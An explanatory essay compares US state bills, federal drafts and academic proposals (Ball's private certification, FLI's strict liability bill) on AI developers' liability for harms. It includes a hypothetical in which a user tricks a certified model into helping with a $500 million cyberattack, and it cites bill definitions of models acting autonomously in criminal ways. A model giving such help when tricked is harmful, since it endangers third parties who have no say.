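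The mildest form of protection is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the company's product was safe until the plaintiff proves otherwise. An affirmative defence goes further and defeats the claim if the company proves it met the safety standard. A full safe harbour bars the claim against any company that meets its conditions, however careless the company was in other ways. Strict liability, by contrast, makes the company pay whether or not it was careful.

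| Design | Who writes the standard | Who checks compliance | What the company gains | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law, in force | NIST or another recognised body | A court, if the state sues | A defence against state penalties | Sue as before |
| Illinois SB 3444, a bill | The developer | Nobody, until someone sues | No liability for catastrophes unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly | Sue over smaller harms, or prove recklessness |
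| Vermont, Maryland and Illinois product liability bills | Mostly the industry, through its best practices | A court, after the harm | A presumption that its product was not defective | Rebut the presumption, or bring a different claim |
| Private certification, a proposal | A private body with a government licence | The same body, every year | No liability in tort for users' misuse | Sue the user, or prove that the developer was grossly negligent, reckless or deceitful |
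| Strict liability for catastrophes, a model bill | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Recover damages without proving carelessness |

### The Texas defence and Colorado's retreat

Texas's AI law, chapter 552 of the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, took effect on 1 January 2026. Many of its bans depend on intent. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime. A company that has broken the law can avoid liability if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A developer's own safety framework probably wouldn't qualify.

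A company that follows NIST's guidance can use the defence only if it also found the problem. If it found the problem through testing or a complaint, it can use the defence without following any framework.

The Texas defence applies only when the state's attorney general sues under this law for penalties or a court order. The penalties are at most $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure, plus up to $40,000 a day if a violation continues. Private citizens can't sue under the law, but it doesn't appear to affect ordinary negligence or product liability claims. If the victim of a cyberattack sued a developer in Texas, compliance with NIST's guidance would only be evidence for the jury to weigh. The defence doesn't cover product liability suits, although Fryc describes several newer bills as following Texas by offering a safe harbour from them.

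Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that deploy certain AI systems to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework or a similar one. It gave companies that followed such a framework a defence against suits by the attorney general, but the defence did not stop injured people from suing. According to Fryc, a state working group later removed the references to outside standards from its proposed revision of the act.

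### A shield for following your own framework

One bill came close to protecting frontier developers simply for publishing their own frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), which OpenAI backed, would have required a developer to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks at release. In return, the developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

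The protocol had to cover subjects such as testing, thresholds and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. A developer had to explain "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could have said that it would use none. It could have followed an undemanding protocol, carelessly released a model that helped someone kill 100 people, and owed the families nothing. The bill required a developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", so one that neglected its monitoring afterwards might also have kept its protection.

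Developers could also qualify without much new work. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice or let a federal agency test its models. Complying with another state's similar law would have been enough too, so a developer that complied with SB 53 might have qualified automatically. A developer could skip the protocol and the report for a new model if it didn't foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.

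A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime. Oddly, a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million in damage could be sued for all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion could be immune. The immunity would thus cover the harms that developers most need a reason to prevent, though a supporter might answer that only the largest claims could bankrupt a developer and that insurers are reluctant to cover them.

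Experts told Fortune (2026) that Illinois bill SB3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. In a WIRED report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI project, also gave it a slim chance of passing. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, and no action has been recorded since, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

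Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers publish safety and child-protection plans and held them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Illinois instead passed SB 315, its annual audit law. The law also requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as the states that have enacted such laws.

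### Presumptions for companies that test

Three other state bills would have given companies weaker protection. The "safe harbor" in Vermont's H.792, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), is only a rebuttable presumption that the product was not defective.

To qualify for protection, a developer would have to document testing and auditing "consistent with industry best practices", reduce foreseeable risks "to the extent possible", and disclose those risks to customers. It would also have to keep a data sheet with its red-teaming results, which the attorney general could request, and include the same information in its terms and conditions. If children were likely to use the product, the developer would also have to assess its effects on their development.

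The presumption gives the developer little extra protection. Under the bill, the plaintiff already has to prove that the developer was careless and that a safer design was feasible. A developer that could show it had reduced every foreseeable risk as far as possible would probably win anyway, since negligence law requires only reasonable precautions. The presumption might help most before trial, when a judge decides whether the plaintiff has enough evidence to continue.

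The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), or SB 3502, is similar but names NIST's framework as an example of best practice. It gives the presumption to a "deployer" that has tested the system, even in the passage that seems meant for developers. A frontier developer that runs its own chatbot would count as a deployer, but one that only supplies the model to another company might not.

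Maryland's HB 712 would have considerably helped some plaintiffs who were partly at fault. Maryland is one of the few states where an injured person who was even slightly careless recovers nothing in a negligence suit. The bill would instead have reduced damages in proportion to the person's fault, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). All three bills preserve other claims, so a plaintiff who couldn't overcome the presumption could still sue for ordinary negligence.

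Neither side in Maryland liked the compromise. The Maryland Association for Justice, which represents the state's trial lawyers, supported the bill but wanted to delete the presumption. Its *2026 Written Testimony* (2026) objected that the presumption would reward companies based on whether they followed best practices "rather than on actual safety outcomes". Even with the presumption, the Maryland Chamber of Commerce opposed the whole bill as "sweeping and unprecedented" in its testimony, *House Bill 712* (2026).

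None of the three appears to have passed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a hearing on 25 February as the last action on the Maryland bill. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) lists nothing for the Vermont bill after its referral to committee on 28 January.

### Proposals in Congress

The main federal proposals address regulation and state power, and none appears to offer developers a safe harbour from injury suits. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would block some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory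 Standard*).

That wording would be a greater threat to SB 53 than to injury suits. Negligence law applies to everyone, so an injured person could argue that it doesn't target AI development. A developer might reply that a verdict requiring more tests has the same effect as a state regulation.

Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

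Congress has been slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Private certification

The most developed argument for a full safe harbour comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to oversee AI developers. Each body would set its own safety and security standards and audit the developers it certified every year. Developers could choose whether to be certified, and by which body. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability) over harm from a user's misuse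 of its model.

A developer would lose the protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it failed to comply with the standards. It also wouldn't be protected for what it does with its own models, so Hugging Face could still sue over a break-in like the one in July 2026. Governments could still enforce consumer-protection laws, as California is trying to do against OpenAI. It is less clear whether the families suing over suicides could still do so, because a developer might argue that the person who died had misused the chatbot.

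Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If a criminal uses a telephone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. Ball argues that because people use intelligence for almost everything, a developer could foresee almost any harm, and that making developers pay for all such harms would destroy the industry.

This overstates what negligence law requires. A developer isn't liable merely because it could foresee a harm, since the plaintiff must also prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The comparison with telephones is also imperfect, because a telephone company only carries a fraudster's words, while a model may write them or supply expertise the criminal lacks.

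### Would the certifiers compete to be lenient?

Ball wants several private oversight bodies to compete, partly to keep costs down and partly to find out which methods work best. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. When factory owners in Gujarat could choose their own auditors, the auditors routinely understated pollution.

Ball's main safeguard is to punish developers collectively for the failures of the private body that certified them. The commission would audit these bodies periodically and could revoke the licence of one that had, for example, ignored violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, even if it had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency, since another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits.

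Ball also suggests rules to keep the bodies independent. These might require their employees to sell shares in AI companies and bar people who had recently worked in the industry from their boards, and a law could limit the proportion of staff with industry experience. The commission would judge applicants mainly on technical competence and have no broad power to make rules, which is meant to protect it from political pressure.

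A commission's threat to revoke a private body's licence may be too severe to be credible. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and if most of them used the same body, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate to do that even after serious misconduct, and developers could count on this and all choose the same lenient body. The commission could make more credible threats if it could also fine a body or suspend its right to certify new models.

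Ball doesn't specify whether revocation would allow lawsuits over harm that had already happened. If it didn't, the people hurt in the disaster that exposed a lax body would still have no claim, and only later victims would benefit.

### The case for protection

Companies want to know what the law requires before they release a model, but they learn it only from juries, which may decide similar cases differently. Ball adds that few cases reach trial, so courts set few precedents to guide developers, and that one bad ruling could delay American AI development for months. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways. But it also warns that rules about procedure can produce "accountability theatre", in which companies generate paperwork instead of making their products safer.

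A safe harbour could also persuade developers to pay for expensive safeguards. If an independent body required outside testing that cost $50 million, a developer that feared a $500 million verdict might pay for it. Under ordinary negligence law, the same spending would improve the developer's chances with a jury but would not guarantee that it avoids liability.

Another benefit is disclosure, because protected developers would have less to fear from looking for dangers and reporting them honestly. Ball also thinks private bodies could pass safety information between competitors, which are wary of sharing it directly because of antitrust law.

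### The case against

Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, oppose broad safe harbours. In comments on a report for California's government, they call them "a risky strategy" because nobody knows how large the risks from AI are or how well the safeguards work (Weil and Arnold 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). A legislature that grants a safe harbour has to decide in advance which precautions are enough, whereas a court can wait until it knows what went wrong.

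Their other main objection is that a safe harbour removes the incentive to do anything the standard doesn't require. For example, suppose a $5 million test would cut the expected harm by $10 million. Under negligence law, a developer that skips the test risks having to pay for the harm. Under a full safe harbour, if the certifier doesn't require the test, running it costs the developer $5 million and doesn't reduce its liability.

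Early standards can also become hard to change, because companies that have built their compliance programmes around one set of tests may resist replacing those tests when they go out of date. Ball argues that competing private bodies would update their standards faster than a government agency could. That is plausible, but these bodies would also have to persuade paying clients to accept stricter standards.

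Victims who never used the model have the least protection. A business customer can negotiate over who bears a loss or choose another supplier, but the owner of a hacked factory has no chance to make a contract with the developer. Weil and Arnold therefore think the case for liability is especially strong when AI harms outsiders. They also point out that a company with no liability has no reason to insure against harming people, so a safe harbour would weaken the market for insurers who might otherwise measure AI risks and pay for the losses.

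In a debate with critics in the comments on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that research casts serious doubt on whether tort liability makes companies take precautions at all. One critic replied that price signals such as liability are still among the better tools society has. The critic also asked why a "financially conflicted group" should set its own standard of care when juries can already consider compliance and remain free to disagree, but thought a version with public oversight looked much better. If Ball is right about the research, the incentives Weil and Arnold describe matter less, but exempting companies from liability is also less certain to make them safer.

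Ball's figures on legal costs don't support a safe harbour by themselves either. Ball writes that only about half the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But that programme replaces most lawsuits with payments from a fund, while Ball's proposal would remove lawsuits without creating a fund.

A rebuttable presumption seems easier to justify than a full safe harbour. Nobody has yet shown which tests predict harm, and in sentencing and employment law, companies often earned credit for compliance through paperwork. Under a presumption, a plaintiff could still prove that the developer was careless if the standard turned out to be bad.

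### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants legislatures to do the opposite. Its model bill, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when people take care. It also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the company holds all the evidence.

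A catastrophe would mean at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Victims could sue directly, and contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers would be void. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

The bill partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would encourage developers to release models for anyone to download, which makes harm harder to trace. A developer that released a model this way would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. But victims would still have to identify the model, and the bill does not address Ramakrishnan's point that strict liability does not account for a model's benefits to the public.

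Pre-release testing would be no defence under this bill, but it would matter under the Future of Life Institute's companion proposal, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether its testing was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". Complying with a voluntary standard would not "by itself defeat liability". Developers would have to keep their test records for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. This rule would make it riskier to lose records, but not to skip the tests that would have produced them.

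### Who would pay for a $500 million attack?

Suppose a private body has certified a developer. A user with few assets tricks the developer's model into helping with a cyberattack that destroys $500 million worth of factory equipment but hurts nobody. The developer met every requirement of its certification but skipped an optional test that would probably have exposed the trick and led it to fix the model.

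| Rule | If skipping the test was careless | If skipping it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer | The factory owners and their insurers |
| An affirmative defence that covers negligence | The owners and their insurers, if the developer proves it met the standard | The owners and their insurers |
| A full safe harbour | The owners and their insurers, unless the developer was grossly negligent, reckless or deceitful | The owners and their insurers |
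| Strict liability | The developer | The developer |

The user is liable under every rule but can't pay. Under negligence law, the certificate would help the developer, and the owners would have to persuade the jury that a careful company would have run the test anyway. Even if they won, they might not recover the full $500 million, because in some states each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame. If the jury put 40% on the developer, the owners would receive only $200 million.

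The Texas defence wouldn't help the developer against the owners, because it applies only to actions by the attorney general. Under a broader affirmative defence that covered negligence, the developer would have to prove that it met the standard. The owners could examine its records and try to show that it hadn't done a required test properly. If the developer still proved that it met the standard, the owners would lose, even if the jury thought that skipping the optional test was careless. Under a rebuttable presumption, the owners could still win by proving that skipping the optional test was careless.

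Under Ball's full safe harbour, the owners would need evidence of something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as managers ignoring an internal warning about this trick. Ball also suggests an optional cap, with full protection only for incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in property damage. This attack would just reach that cap, so the parties would have a strong reason to dispute the exact amount of damage. Ball acknowledges that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

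Illinois's SB 3444 wouldn't protect the developer, because the damage is below $1 billion. For the same reason, the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill wouldn't help the owners, unless the attack also disrupted critical infrastructure or the model caused enough other damage within 12 months. In both cases, the owners would have to sue for ordinary negligence.

The affirmative defence and the safe harbour change the result only when the developer met the standard but was still careless. They protect the developer from a jury that finds the standard too low. Strict liability moves the loss from the factory owners to the company that profits from the model, but this changes the result only when the developer was careful.

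A legislature could protect certified developers and still compensate the factory owners. Vaccine makers have a version of this arrangement, in which a tax on each dose funds compensation. A similar fee on certified developers would give them a predictable cost, and the owners could claim from the fund, not only from a user with no money.
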